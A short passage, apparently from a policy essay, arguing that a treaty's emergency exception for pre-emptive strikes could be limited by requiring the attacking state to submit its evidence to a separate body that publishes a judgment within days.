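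A treaty could meet the objection about speed with an exception for emergencies, but governments tend to stretch exceptions. Israel's defence minister called the February 2026 attack on Iran pre-emptive, although the IAEA had reported Iran to the Council twenty years earlier. To limit this, the treaty could require a state that acts first to give its evidence to the separate body when it attacks, and require the body to publish its judgment within days. This would not delay the strike, and a state with good evidence would lose little except some secrecy about its sources.
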